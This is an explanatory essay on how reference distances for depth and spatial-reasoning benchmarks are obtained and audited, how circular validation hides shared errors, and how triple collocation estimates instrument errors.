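To test whether a model places an object correctly in a room, evaluators need to know where the camera was. In *motion capture*, fixed infrared cameras around the room triangulate reflective markers on the moving camera, typically to within about a millimetre. This gives the markers' position, not the lens's, so evaluators also have to measure the offset and angle between them. Errors in the angle matter more at greater distances. An error of 0.1 degrees moves a point 10 m away by about 1.7 cm.

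Outdoors, a satellite receiver finds its position by timing radio signals from at least four satellites. Three would be enough if its clock were perfect, and the fourth lets it correct the clock. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds causes a 3 m error in the measured distance to a satellite. An ordinary receiver is accurate to a few metres under open sky, and corrections from a nearby base station can reduce the error to a few centimetres. Among tall buildings, signals bounce off walls and arrive late, which can raise the error to metres again.

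Jung and colleagues instead used a robot arm to carry the cameras along a recorded path. Its manufacturer rates its positions as repeatable to 0.1 mm. When the researchers calculated the location of the arm's tool tip from many different poses, the results stayed within 0.16 mm. The arm's reach limited the recordings to the corners of rooms.

### Lining up two sensors

An accurate distance reading still gives a wrong reference if it is matched to the wrong moment or pixel. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 cm in 20 milliseconds, so a 20-millisecond clock offset between its camera and its laser scanner makes the reference distance to a parked car wrong by 28 cm. At that speed, a rotating scanner that takes a tenth of a second per turn moves 1.4 m during the turn, so software has to correct each point for this motion. The correction works for parked cars but not for oncoming ones, whose speed is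 unknown.

The scanner and the camera also sit in different places. Developers use the measured offset and angle between them to find the pixel where each laser point belongs. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of 0.2 degrees in the angle moves the points by about 3.5 pixels. This shift hardly matters in the middle of a wall, but at the edge of a post in front of the wall, it can assign the wall's distance of 8 m to a pixel that shows the post at 4 m. The same error can occur even with perfect alignment, because the laser may reach a part of the wall that the post hides from the camera.

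Jung and colleagues avoided most of these problems by stopping the robot before every picture. They also triggered their sensors one at a time, because three of them emit infrared light and would have interfered with each other.

### How four benchmarks got their reference depths

The reference distances in KITTI, the set of driving scenes, come from a rotating laser scanner on the roof of a car, with a nominal accuracy of about 2 cm. The points are sparse, so most pixels have no reference. The measurements are also subject to all the alignment problems of moving vehicles, which the 2 cm figure does not include.

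The depths in NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, come from Microsoft's first Kinect, a structured-light sensor with a focal length of about 580 pixels and a baseline of about 7.5 cm. If its matching error is 0.1 pixel, the formula gives a depth error of about 1 cm at 2 m and 6 cm at 5 m. Where the sensor returned nothing, the dataset's developers estimated depths from the surroundings, so a network that disagrees with those pixels may not be wrong.

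DIODE's reference depths come from a FARO Focus S350, a laser scanner made for surveying. Jiang and colleagues give its nominal range as 0.6 to 350 m and its error as about 1 mm. The scanner returns nothing for the sky or for very shiny surfaces, so the outdoor photographs have reference depths for only some of their pixels. A network could therefore estimate the depth of shop windows badly without lowering its score.

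Jung and colleagues built the HAMMER dataset to measure sensor errors. They first used two structured-light scanners to make detailed 3D models of the furniture, the backgrounds and 64 household objects. They sprayed glass and other difficult surfaces with a coating that later evaporates, so that the scanners could measure them. Next they arranged the objects on a table and touched each one with a robot's tip to find its exact position. Software then drew the 3D models from each camera's viewpoint and recorded the depth at every pixel. HAMMER therefore has reference depths for glass, where an ordinary depth camera would have failed.

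The stated labelling error of 0.80 mm doesn't apply to large objects or the background. *Is my Depth Ground-Truth Good Enough?* (2022), an earlier version of the paper by Jung, Ruhkamp and colleagues, explains that the robot couldn't reach them. The researchers instead placed them using a partial scan of the scene, then adjusted them by hand until the drawn outlines fitted the photographs. They describe this method as less accurate but don't give a figure for its error.

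Most depth networks got the empty tables in HAMMER wrong, and the networks are a much more likely source of those failures than the reference depths. The researchers may have had to place things such as tables and walls by hand, so the reference depths for these could be off by more than a millimetre. But a depth estimate that fails δ1 at a distance of 1 m is at least 20 cm too small or 25 cm too large, and a table misplaced by that much would visibly fail to fit the photographs.

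### What networks learn from different sensors

Jung and colleagues recorded each HAMMER scene with three depth sensors and trained the same small network on each sensor's readings in turn. They then gave it photographs from three test scenes and scored its depths against the scanned 3D models. The 2022 version of the paper also includes a network trained on the scanned models themselves. The errors are root mean square errors in millimetres:

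| Source of training depths | Whole image | Background | Textured objects | Reflective objects | Transparent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect time of flight | 113 | 111 | 54 | 88 | 208 |
| Direct time of flight | 78 | 70 | 38 | 72 | 208 |
| Active stereo | 72 | 72 | 51 | 52 | 87 |
| Scanned 3D models | 21 | 17 | 28 | 37 | 45 |

The networks reproduced their sensors' errors. Both time-of-flight sensors measured through glass, and the networks trained on them were 208 mm off on transparent objects, more than twice the error of the network trained on active stereo. On textured objects, however, direct time of flight gave better results than active stereo. The last row looks better partly because training and test depths came from the same procedure, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

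Some networks were trained without depth readings and learned instead from how the picture changes as the camera moves. They did worse on the whole image, with errors between 155 and 180 mm, but on transparent objects their errors were 50 to 66 mm, lower than those of any network trained on a depth sensor's readings.

The 2022 version also scored each network against readings from its own sensor, as happens when a benchmark uses one depth camera for everything. The error on transparent objects fell from 208 to 90 mm for the direct time-of-flight network and from 208 to 56 mm for the indirect one. The errors fell because the networks had learned to make the same mistake as the reference, not because they had improved.

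With active stereo, the error over the whole image rose instead, from 72 to 87 mm, probably because part of that sensor's error is random noise. A network can't learn to predict this noise, so it raises the network's measured error. A poor reference can make a model look better or worse, depending on whether the model shares the reference's errors.

The main results come from a small network with an older design. Jung and colleagues also trained two larger networks, DPT and MiDaS, from scratch and found the same trend. Networks trained on many datasets may be less affected by any single sensor's errors, but this experiment didn't test them.

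### From the scan to the answer key

Benchmarks for VLMs add more steps. Benchmark developers usually start from a 3D scan of a room in which other people have labelled the objects and drawn boxes around them. Software then calculates the answers from the boxes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ReVSI*, audited VSI-Bench, a widely used set of questions about videos of indoor scenes. They checked every question about object counts, object sizes and room sizes by hand. Some objects clearly visible in the video were missing from the scan's labels, and others had the wrong name. Stray points in the scans had tilted the boxes around some objects and changed the objects' measured sizes. Some doors and windows had heights that no real door or window has. VSI-Bench measured room sizes with an algorithm that outlines the scanned points, and this algorithm makes errors when the scan is noisy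 or the room has no clear boundary.

Errors like these can cost a perfect model points, because its correct answers then differ from the key.

A second problem is that VSI-Bench calculated its answers from the complete scan, while most VLMs receive only a few frames of the video. If none of those frames shows the sofa, the model can't measure the distance to it. Zhang and colleagues counted how many questions still had a valid answer when a model received 16, 32 or 64 evenly spaced frames:

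| Question about | Questions | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 565 | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Distance in metres | 834 | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Object size | 953 | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Which object is nearest | 710 | 54% | 80% | 92% |
| Direction | 968 | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Order of appearance | 618 | 28% | 48% | 70% |
| All six types | 4,648 | 67% | 84% | 92% |

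With 16 frames, a third of these questions had no valid answer. The true share is higher, because this count treats every answer in the key as correct for the full video.

For their replacement benchmark, Zhang and colleagues relabelled 5,365 objects in 381 scenes by hand, checking the boxes against the video, and wrote a separate answer key for each number of frames. They then tested models from 2025 on both benchmarks. The scores are out of 100:

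| Model | VSI-Bench, all tasks | ReVSI, all tasks | VSI-Bench, distance in metres | ReVSI, distance in metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 60.9 | 38.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.2 | 50.9 | 33.4 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.8 | 53.3 | 57.0 | 65.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.8 | 54.1 | 39.2 | 60.6 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 67.5 | 49.1 | 50.5 | 60.5 |

Cambrian-S-7B, a small open model trained for spatial questions, has the highest overall score of the five models on VSI-Bench and the lowest on ReVSI. For each of the two proprietary models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the overall score is nearly the same on both benchmarks.

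These differences don't show how much the faulty answers alone mattered, because ReVSI changed the questions too. Always answering "2" scores 62% on VSI-Bench's counting questions. Zhang and colleagues removed much of that bias, and Qwen3-VL-32B's counting score dropped from 74.0 to 46.9. They also removed distances below 1 m, which helps explain why all five models did better on distances. The score depends on the percentage error, and an error of 20 cm is 20% of 1 m but only 4% of 5 m.

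### Wrong frames and wrong moments

A calculation can also go wrong even when the scan and the labels are correct. In *RESTI*, Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026) recalculated the answers to STI-Bench, a set of 2,064 multiple-choice questions about positions and motion in more than 300 videos from ScanNet (rooms), Waymo (driving) and Omni6DPose (objects).

The largest errors were in questions about where an object is relative to the camera. ScanNet stores its object boxes in one world frame and its camera positions in another, with the floor plan turned and shifted between the two. The calculation therefore needs two steps:

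position in camera frame = P⁻¹ × A⁻¹ × position in the box frame

A⁻¹ converts the object's position to the frame used for the camera positions, and P⁻¹ converts the result to the camera's own frame. STI-Bench's answers match a calculation that leaves out A⁻¹. In one video, a white table is actually 3.19 m in front of the camera and 1.26 m to the right, but the answer key placed it 2.12 m behind the camera and 8.53 m to the right, an error of 9.15 m. Even a model that located the table correctly would have had to choose a wrong position to get credit. Across the ScanNet questions of this type, the median distance to the nearest real object was 2.61 m for the published positions and 6 mm for the corrected ones.

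For another group of questions, about how far the camera turned, the answer key used an angle in a vertical plane, which changes when the camera tilts up or down. For one ScanNet video it gave −163 degrees, while the horizontal turn was +147 degrees. In the Waymo questions about the camera's position, 90 of the 121 answers that Sun and colleagues kept came from the wrong moment in the recording. Correcting the time changed the camera's recorded position by a median of 0.77 m, and by 31.6 m in one case.

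Some questions had no single answer to correct. For example, 287 asked for the camera's position without naming a time, although the camera was moving. Sun and colleagues sorted all 2,064 questions as follows:

| Result of the audit | Questions |
|---|---|
| Original value confirmed | 652 |
| Value corrected | 547 |
| Value recalculated under a clearer definition | 583 |
| Question removed | 282 |

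Fewer than a third of the questions kept their original value. Sun and colleagues didn't run any models on the two versions, so the effect on scores is unknown. They also assumed the labels in the three source datasets were correct, so any errors in those labels remain in the repaired benchmark.

### How small a model error a reference can resolve

If the errors of the model and the reference are independent, meaning that they do not rise and fall together, and neither is wrong on average, then their squares add:

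measured error² = model error² + reference error²

When the reference's error is a third of the model's, the measured error is only about 5% too large. When the two are equal, it is 41% too large, and an evaluator can no longer tell how much of it belongs to the model. As a rule of thumb, then, a reference can resolve model errors down to about three times its own. For a single reading under good conditions, this gives:

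| Reference | Its own error | Smallest model error it can resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Small scanned objects in HAMMER | 0.8 mm | 2.4 mm |
| Survey laser scanner, as in DIODE | 1 mm | 3 mm |
| Motion capture, for position | about 1 mm | 3 mm |
| Time-of-flight camera (Azure Kinect) | 17 mm | 5 cm |
| Laser scanner on a car, as in KITTI | 2 cm | 6 cm |
| Stereo camera with a 0.1 m baseline, at 2 m | 0.6 cm | 2 cm |
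| The same stereo camera at 10 m | 14 cm | 43 cm |
| Reconstruction from photographs, scale 1% off | 1% of distance | 3% of distance |
| Satellite positioning with a base station | a few cm | about 10 cm |

Jung and colleagues cite the figure for the Azure Kinect, a more recent time-of-flight camera from Microsoft, for comparison with HAMMER. Averaging many readings can reveal a constant error in the model that is smaller than the reference's errors, as long as those errors are random. Averaging doesn't remove errors caused by a misaligned sensor or by glass.

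All of these references are accurate enough for δ1 on ordinary surfaces, because δ1 tolerates large errors. But the stricter version of δ1, with a factor of about 1.03, allows an error of roughly 30 cm at 10 m, which is less than the stereo camera in the table can resolve at that distance. And if a robot needs depth estimates accurate to within 1 cm to pick up a cup, an engineer can't use a time-of-flight camera to check whether they are good enough.

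## How a validation becomes circular

A *circular validation* is a check whose reference shares data, assumptions or errors with the model under test. Comparing the two hides any error they share. Their squared errors add only if the errors are independent.

### The shared error cancels

Let T be the true distance and c an error that the model and the reference have in common. Each also has some noise of its own:

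model = T + c + model noise

reference = T + c + reference noise

Subtracting one from the other gives:

model − reference = model noise − reference noise

The true distance is supposed to drop out of this difference, but c drops out with it.

Suppose the warehouse company trained its VLM on distances from a stereo camera. The two lenses are 10 cm apart, but someone typed 11 cm into the software. Stereo depth is proportional to the baseline, so every distance came out 10% too long, and the model learned to answer 10% too long. The company now checks the model against the same stereo camera, and afterwards an engineer gets out a tape measure:

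| Tape measure | Stereo camera | Model | Model minus stereo | Model minus tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 2.20 m | 2.21 m | +0.01 m | +0.21 m |
| 4.00 m | 4.41 m | 4.38 m | −0.03 m | +0.38 m |
| 6.00 m | 6.59 m | 6.62 m | +0.03 m | +0.62 m |
| 8.00 m | 8.80 m | 8.79 m | −0.01 m | +0.79 m |

The average relative error is 0.4% against the stereo camera and 10% against the tape. Measuring another thousand shelves with the stereo camera would average out the noise but would not reveal the 10% error. A robot 5 m from a shelf would estimate the distance as 5.5 m. If it planned to stop half a metre short, it would drive 5 m and hit the shelf.

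The comparison also penalizes more accurate models. A model that gave the true distances would differ from the stereo camera's readings by 9%, so the company would reject it in favour of the one that causes collisions with shelves.

Often a model and a reference share only part of their errors. If neither is wrong on average and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

measured error² = model error² + reference error² − 2 × ρ × model error × reference error

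If the model and the reference each have errors of 10 cm, and those errors are independent, the measured error is 14 cm, which overstates the model's error. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.9, the measured error is 4.5 cm, less than half the model's real error. An evaluator can't calculate ρ without knowing the true distances, so they have to judge the risk of correlated errors from how the model and the reference were made.

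### A reference algorithm can set the ranking

Camera localisation means working out a camera's position and direction from a picture it took of a place already mapped. People can't read a camera's position off a photograph, so benchmark developers usually run a trusted algorithm and treat its output as the truth. In *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation*, Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues (2021) tested whether the choice of that algorithm affects which method ranks first.

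One of the two test collections Brachmann and colleagues used was 7Scenes, which consists of recordings of seven small indoor spaces made with a Kinect depth sensor. Its developers got the camera positions from KinectFusion, a program that merges the depth readings into a 3D model and places each new frame to minimise the 3D distance between its readings and the model's surfaces. Brachmann and colleagues calculated a second set of positions from the colour pictures, using standard software for reconstruction from photographs. That software projects distinctive points in the scene back into each picture and places the camera to minimise the distance in the image between the projected points and the pixels where they appeared.

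Each set of positions was better by its own measure. In a kitchen scene, the average distance in the image fell from 1.73 pixels with the original positions to 1.13 with the new ones. Across the collection, however, the depth readings lined up better with the original positions. The two sets differed by centimetres, and Brachmann and colleagues think a person inspecting the results would be unlikely to notice the difference.

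They then scored six localisation methods by the share of test pictures that each placed within 5 cm and 5 degrees of the reference. The results on 7Scenes for two of the methods were:

| Method | Depth-based reference | Same, with test positions refined from the images | Image-based reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Search, which matches points in images | 68.7% | 79.5% | 98.5% |
| DSAC* with depth, which matches points in 3D | 94.7% | 93.2% | 95.3% |

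Active Search, then nearly ten years old, went from last place to first. DSAC* with depth fell from first place to near the bottom because other methods overtook it, although its score hardly changed.

Brachmann and colleagues explain this by what each method minimises, since the pattern of small errors that every reference algorithm leaves depends on that quantity. Active Search and the image-based reference both minimise distances in the image and use the same type of image feature, so Active Search tends to repeat that reference's errors. DSAC* with depth and KinectFusion both align points in the room. They also use readings from the same Kinect, which may contribute to their agreement, but the experiment didn't separate the two causes.

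The middle column gives the clearest evidence. Active Search needs a map built from training pictures, and switching to the image-based reference changed that map as well as the test positions, so a better map could explain some of the gain. For the middle column, Brachmann and colleagues left the training positions alone and adjusted only the test positions, using the image-based criterion. Active Search gained 11 percentage points with the same method and map. The other 19 points came when the map changed too, so similarity to the reference may not account for all of them.

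Other researchers had concluded from benchmarks like these that depth sensors beat ordinary pictures indoors and that learned methods beat classical ones. Brachmann and colleagues argue that both conclusions depend on the reference. They see no complete solution, but suggest publishing several references for each benchmark, comparing only methods that are equally similar to the reference, or setting tolerances wide enough that switching references makes no difference.

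Two references can still share an error. In this study, the researchers took the scale of the image-based positions from the Kinect-based ones, because photographs alone don't determine scale. If the Kinect's distances were 1% too long, both references would be 1% too large, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

### When a depth network writes the questions

A VLM needs millions of questions with answers to learn distances. Measuring that many scenes with a sensor would take too long, so developers often run a depth network on ordinary photographs and calculate the answers from its output. A label that comes from another model, instead of a sensor or a person, is called a *pseudo-label*.

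*SpatialVLM*, by Chen, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, did this with 10 million images. One program outlined the objects in each photograph and another described them in a few words. The depth network ZoeDepth estimated the depth of each pixel, which turned the picture into a cloud of 3D points. Other code measured the distances between objects, rounded them as a person might, and used them to answer template questions such as "How far is [A] from [B]?" This produced 2 billion questions with answers. If ZoeDepth put a sofa and a table 20% too far apart, the distance in the training answer was also 20% too long.

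Chen and colleagues tested SpatialVLM on 546 questions that people wrote and answered about photographs not used for the training questions. Holding back some of the training questions would have been easier, but their answers relied on ZoeDepth's depth estimates, so a VLM that had learned all of ZoeDepth's errors would have got full marks. Of the 546 questions, 215 had a numerical answer. SpatialVLM's answer was between half and twice the annotators' figure on 37.2% of these. A VLM with the same architecture but without the spatial training data did so on 33.9%.

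These test answers are independent of ZoeDepth, but they are annotators' estimates from web pictures, not measurements. Chen and colleagues describe them as noisy, noting that people like to round 0.8 m up to 1 m. Someone judging distance from a photograph relies on the same image cues as the model, so a picture of a doll's house could mislead both in the same way, and the model's wrong answer would be marked correct.

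SpatialVLM did well on objects between 1 m and 10 m from the camera, which is also the range where ZoeDepth is reliable. Chen and colleagues conclude that their model inherits the biases of the networks that produced its training data. In another experiment, they added increasing amounts of random noise to accurate training answers from a robot's depth camera. The share of the model's answers between half and twice the annotators' figure stayed between 56% and 61%. A VLM can apparently learn despite random errors in its training answers, which partly cancel over many examples. An error that makes every answer 10% too long would not cancel, and the experiment didn't include one.

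Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *SpatialRGPT*, used a similar pipeline for training but a different kind of test. Their training depths came from Metric3Dv2, with a second network estimating the focal length and a third the tilt of the camera, so an error in any of the three could end up in the answers. For their test, SpatialRGPT-Bench, they took 3D boxes around objects from existing datasets:

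| | SpatialVLM | SpatialRGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 10 million | 1 million |
| Source of depth for the training answers | ZoeDepth | Metric3Dv2 |
| Test questions | 546 | 1,406 |
| Source of the test answers | People looking at photographs | 3D boxes from street and room datasets, some of them computer-generated |
| What training and test still share | Image cues that could mislead people and model alike | The code that turns objects into questions and answers |

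The boxes don't depend on Metric3Dv2, so a scale error that SpatialRGPT learned from that network would lower its score. But the same code generated the training and test questions, so SpatialRGPT learned that code's conventions, such as which points to measure between and how to define an object's width. A competing VLM that measured between different points would lose marks for a correct answer.

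Cheng and colleagues partly checked for this by having GPT-4 reword the questions and answers. SpatialRGPT-7B still got 90.0% of comparison questions right, such as which of two objects is taller, against 91.8% with the original wording, so its success evidently didn't depend on familiar phrases. But rewording doesn't change which points the code measures between, so the advantage on numerical questions could remain.

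GPT-4 answered the SpatialRGPT-Bench questions without the pictures, knowing only what kind of objects they were about. It came within 25% of the correct width on 52% of questions, while SpatialRGPT-7B, which saw the pictures, did so on 50%. On straight-line distances, GPT-4 scored 22% and SpatialRGPT-7B 41%. The width score therefore can't show that a model has measured anything, because knowing how wide a car usually is works about as well. This also matters for later work, because *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (2025) uses SpatialRGPT-Bench as its main spatial test.

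### The same sensor and the same scenes

A model can share errors with its reference even when none of its training labels came from another model. In the HAMMER experiments, for example, networks trained on time-of-flight readings looked far more accurate on transparent objects when the same sensor also supplied the reference.

A related problem arises when the test scenes come from a dataset the model trained on. Five of the 11 depth networks that Jiang and colleagues compared had trained on DDAD, one of the test benchmarks. Their advantage on that benchmark isn't evidence of how well they would do on an unfamiliar road.

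Developers usually divide a dataset so that no picture appears in both training and testing. This prevents a network from relying on memorised answers, but both sets typically come from the same cameras, mounted at the same height on the same kind of car. A network can then learn to estimate an object's distance from how far below the horizon it appears, using a rule that works in every test picture but fails when the camera is mounted higher, on a lorry.

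Cheng and colleagues considered this problem when they chose Metric3Dv2. They warn that depth networks fine-tuned on a single dataset, such as KITTI or NYU, may learn that dataset's typical scale. Their test images come from the validation and test splits of the source datasets, and SpatialRGPT was not trained on them. This does not rule out that the depth network used to generate its training answers was trained on those images.

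### A model's agreement with itself

Checking a model's answers from several viewpoints against each other compares the model only with itself. Researchers sometimes treat steady answers as a sign that the model understands the geometry, and the check is attractive because it needs no sensor. But if each answer is T + b + noise, where T is the true value and b is the same error every time, then b cancels when one answer is subtracted from another, as it did with the stereo camera, and only noise remains.

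Steadiness is still necessary, because a model that is right from every viewpoint has to give the same distance each time. If a model gives 2 m from one side of the room and 3 m from the other, at least one answer must be wrong by half a metre or more. But steadiness alone proves little, since a model that outputs 2 m for everything is perfectly steady.

Bhat and Yamasaki (June 2026) built their benchmark, ViewDiag, to tell these cases apart. It contains 1,308 questions about 176 pairs of objects in 80 scenes, with each pair seen from two to ten viewpoints. Of the questions, 941 are about computer-generated rooms from Hypersim, 295 about streets from KITTI360 and 72 about real rooms from ScanNet. The correct distances come from the datasets' depth data and camera intrinsics.

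The table gives the average error, the share of questions that received the model's single most common answer, and the *effective support*, which is the number of different answers a model would have if it used them all equally often. ZoeDepth is a depth network, and DepthLM is a VLM adapted to estimate depth. The rest are general-purpose VLMs:

| Model | Average error | Most common answer | Effective support |
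|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 1% | 450 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 m | 4% | 147 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19% | 12 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 m | 30% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40% | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 56% | 3.2 |

LLaVA answered more than half of the questions with the same number, whatever the scene. InternVL3, MiniCPM and Qwen2-VL have nearly the same error, and their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the table doesn't show which is most accurate. These are small open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest current systems behave.

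To see how much of the error came from a wrong scale, Bhat and Yamasaki multiplied all of a model's answers by the single factor that best fitted the reference distances. The error of VILA1.5-3B, another small VLM, fell from 15.14 m to 6.84 m, which means that a wrong scale caused much of it. The error of Qwen2-VL-7B fell only from 6.42 m to 5.89 m, so no single factor would remove most of its error, though a different factor for each scene might.

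Qwen2-VL-7B's average error was 1.03 m on ScanNet, 3.65 m on Hypersim and 16.57 m on KITTI360. KITTI360's street scenes make up 23% of the questions but 58% of the model's total error. ZoeDepth's overall lead comes from these scenes, where its average error was only 8.10 m. Calculating from the published averages gives ZoeDepth an error of about 3.6 m on the two indoor datasets combined, slightly worse than Qwen2-VL-7B's 3.5 m.

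ZoeDepth's lead may come partly from a shared source. Cheng and colleagues suspect ZoeDepth, among other networks, of learning the scale of KITTI, and KITTI360 is a later driving dataset from the same project. ViewDiag therefore doesn't establish that depth networks in general are better grounded than VLMs.

Bhat and Yamasaki combine error and repetition into an *evidence sensitivity score*, the average error multiplied by the share of the most common answer. ZoeDepth scores 0.05 and LLaVA 4.32, where lower is better. Bhat and Yamasaki call the score a heuristic, and rounding can distort it. A depth network outputs many decimal places, so it rarely repeats a number exactly, while a VLM tends to answer in round figures. Two models with the same average error could therefore get very different scores. Another weakness is that the score measures repetition across the whole test, not between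 views of the same pair.

Variety can also come from error. There are 176 pairs, each with one true distance, so a perfect model's effective support could be at most 176. ZoeDepth's is 450, so its answers must have changed between views of the same pair. The changes may have been tiny, because 2.31 m and 2.32 m count as different answers, but the score can't penalize them.

The paper also compares the models' internal states when a model gives the same answer for two views. In all 512 sampled pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B's states differed noticeably although its answer did not. Bhat and Yamasaki interpret this as a fault in how the model turns its states into answers. But a model that correctly estimated the same distance from two different pictures would also have different states and the same answer, so the comparison is evidence of a fault only when the answers are known to be wrong.

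### Who checks the tape measure?

A tape measure exposed the error in the warehouse, but somebody had to check the tape too. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, explains that testing a theory about a quantity requires a reliable way to measure it, while testing the measurements requires some theory of the quantity, so each seems to need the other first. Philosophers call this the *problem of coordination*.

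The standard example is the thermometer. A liquid thermometer works only if the liquid expands evenly as it gets warmer. The physicist Ernst Mach pointed out in the 1890s that different liquids expand at different rates. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two fixed points might read 50 and 44 in a lukewarm bath between those points. To decide which liquid expands evenly, an experimenter would need to know the bath's real temperature, which would require a thermometer they already trusted. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen says that before the first thermometer, "there is no thermometer to settle that question". Mach concluded that the choice of liquid was a convention.

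The philosopher Hasok Chang replies that measurement can improve without a perfect starting point. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) traces the stages. People began with the feeling of hot and cold. They noticed that liquid in a tube rose and fell roughly in step with that feeling, and used this to build instruments without numbers. These instruments then showed where the feeling was wrong. Caves, for example, seem warmer in winter but are warmer in summer. Thermometers with numbers came later and allowed finer tests. Each stage relied on the one before and corrected some of its mistakes.

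Experiments also limited the choice of fluid. Tal describes how nineteenth-century researchers settled on air after finding that thermometers filled with some fluids gave more reproducible results than others. They were checking whether the readings agreed with each other, much like asking a VLM the same question from several viewpoints. This could rule out a fluid that gave inconsistent readings, but it couldn't prove that air expands evenly.

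Another reply relies on agreement between different methods. Isaac's example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the electric charge on oil drops, where the same jiggling was only a nuisance. A mistake in the theory of jiggling would have distorted Perrin's result much more than Millikan's, yet the two values agreed. *Pluralizing measurement* finds the same strategy in the long effort to measure how flattened the Earth is, where scientists made progress by adding methods that used different physical effects.

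Philosophers disagree about what such agreement proves. Chang and van Fraassen hold that nobody can compare a measurement with reality directly, so success can only mean that theories, instruments and results fit together. Isaac argues that methods with different assumptions would not converge on the same precise number unless something in the world fixed it. People who test depth models can leave this question open, because on either view agreement counts for more when the methods could easily have disagreed. Measuring length is also far more settled than measuring temperature was in 1800, and a good tape measure is calibrated through a long chain of comparisons with better standards.

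### Could the check have failed?

All measurement depends on earlier measurement, so some circularity is unavoidable. It does harm when a check would give the same result whether the model was right or wrong. The practical test is to name a specific error and ask whether the check would fail if the model had it.

Probability makes this more precise. By Bayes' rule:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the model is right / chance of agreement if it is wrong)

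Suppose the engineer starts with even odds that the model's scale is right. A model with the right scale would match the tape 95% of the time, and one with a 10% error would match it 5% of the time. A match with the tape therefore raises the odds to 19 to 1. The model learned its distances from the stereo camera, so it would match that camera 95% of the time whether or not the camera's scale was right. A match with the camera therefore leaves the odds even.

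The same check can be useless for one error and useful for another:

| Check | An error it could reveal | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model against the sensor that supplied its training distances | Failure in scenes unlike the training data | The sensor's wrong scale |
| VLM against held-back pseudo-labels | Failure to learn from the training answers | Any error of the depth network that wrote them |
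| VLM against sensor-based boxes, with shared question code | Wrong scale | A badly chosen definition of distance |
| Localisation method against a similar reference algorithm | Placing the camera in the wrong part of the room | Errors of a few centimetres that both make |
| Model against its own answers from other viewpoints | Answers that change when they shouldn't | A constant error or a habitual answer |

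The company can still use its stereo camera for some checks, because the wrong baseline multiplies every distance by 1.1 and leaves the proportions of the scene unchanged. The engineer can use it to detect that the model makes a straight shelf look bent, or that it gets wrong which of two crates is in front. To check distances in metres, the engineer needs an instrument whose scale doesn't come from that camera. A tape measure and a few shelves are enough to find a 10% error.

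## Comparing independent measurements when none is perfect

A tape measure can expose a 10% error in the model's estimate because its own error is much smaller. Across a loading yard, an engineer may have only instruments whose errors are about as large as the model's. Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2012) explain in *Triple collocation* that two such instruments are not enough. The differences between their readings don't show how much of the error comes from each instrument. With a third instrument, the engineer can work this out, provided that the errors of all three are independent.

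### Three instruments and three unknown errors

*Triple collocation* estimates the errors of three instruments from how their readings vary together. Stoffelen (1998), in *Scatterometry*, introduced it for measurements of wind at sea. "Collocation" means that all three instruments measure the same quantity at the same place and time. If T is the true value and e1, e2 and e3 are random errors, the model is:

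reading 1 = T + e1

reading 2 = a2 × T + b2 + e2

reading 3 = a3 × T + b3 + e3

Instruments 2 and 3 may have a wrong scale (a) and a constant offset (b). The method measures these errors relative to instrument 1, whose scale and zero point are assumed to be correct.

The calculation uses *covariances*. The covariance of instruments 1 and 2, written C12, is the average product of their readings' deviations from their own means. C11 is simply the variance of instrument 1's readings. Independent errors average out of the covariance between two different instruments, so if V is the variance of the true values:

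C12 = a2 × V

C13 = a3 × V

C23 = a2 × a3 × V

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves V. The readings of instrument 1 vary by V plus that instrument's own error, which gives:

error variance of instrument 1 = C11 − C12 × C13 / C23

Swapping the numbers gives the formula for the other two instruments. No step requires the true value of any single distance.

In an invented example, a VLM, a stereo camera and a radar each estimate the distance to the same crates in a yard. The true distances have a variance of 4 m², and all three instruments have the right scale. Their typical errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 m, so their error variances are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25 m². The variances of their readings are 4.04, 4.09 and 4.25 m², and the covariance between any two is 4 m². For the VLM's error variance, the formula gives 4.04 − 4 × 4 / 4 = 0.04. It recovers 0.09 and 0.25 for the other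 two in the same way.

These figures assume an unlimited number of crates. *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization* (Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues, 2012) derives the uncertainty for finite samples when the instruments already share a scale. With 100 crates, the estimate of 0.04 for the VLM has a standard error of about 0.02, and reducing that to 0.002 takes 10,000 crates.

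The method also assumes that each instrument's error variance is the same at every distance. Stereo error grows with the square of the distance, so an engineer would have to analyse near and far crates separately.

### When two of the three share an error

Now let the VLM have learned its distances from the stereo camera, so that both misjudge the same crates in the same direction. This shared error varies from crate to crate with a variance of 0.16 m². It adds 0.16 to the variance of both sets of readings and to C12, while C13 and C23 stay at 4:

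| Instrument | Actual error variance | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| VLM | 0.20 | 4.20 − 4.16 × 4 / 4 = 0.04 |
| Stereo camera | 0.25 | 4.25 − 4.16 × 4 / 4 = 0.09 |
| Radar | 0.25 | 4.25 − 4 × 4 / 4.16 = 0.40 |

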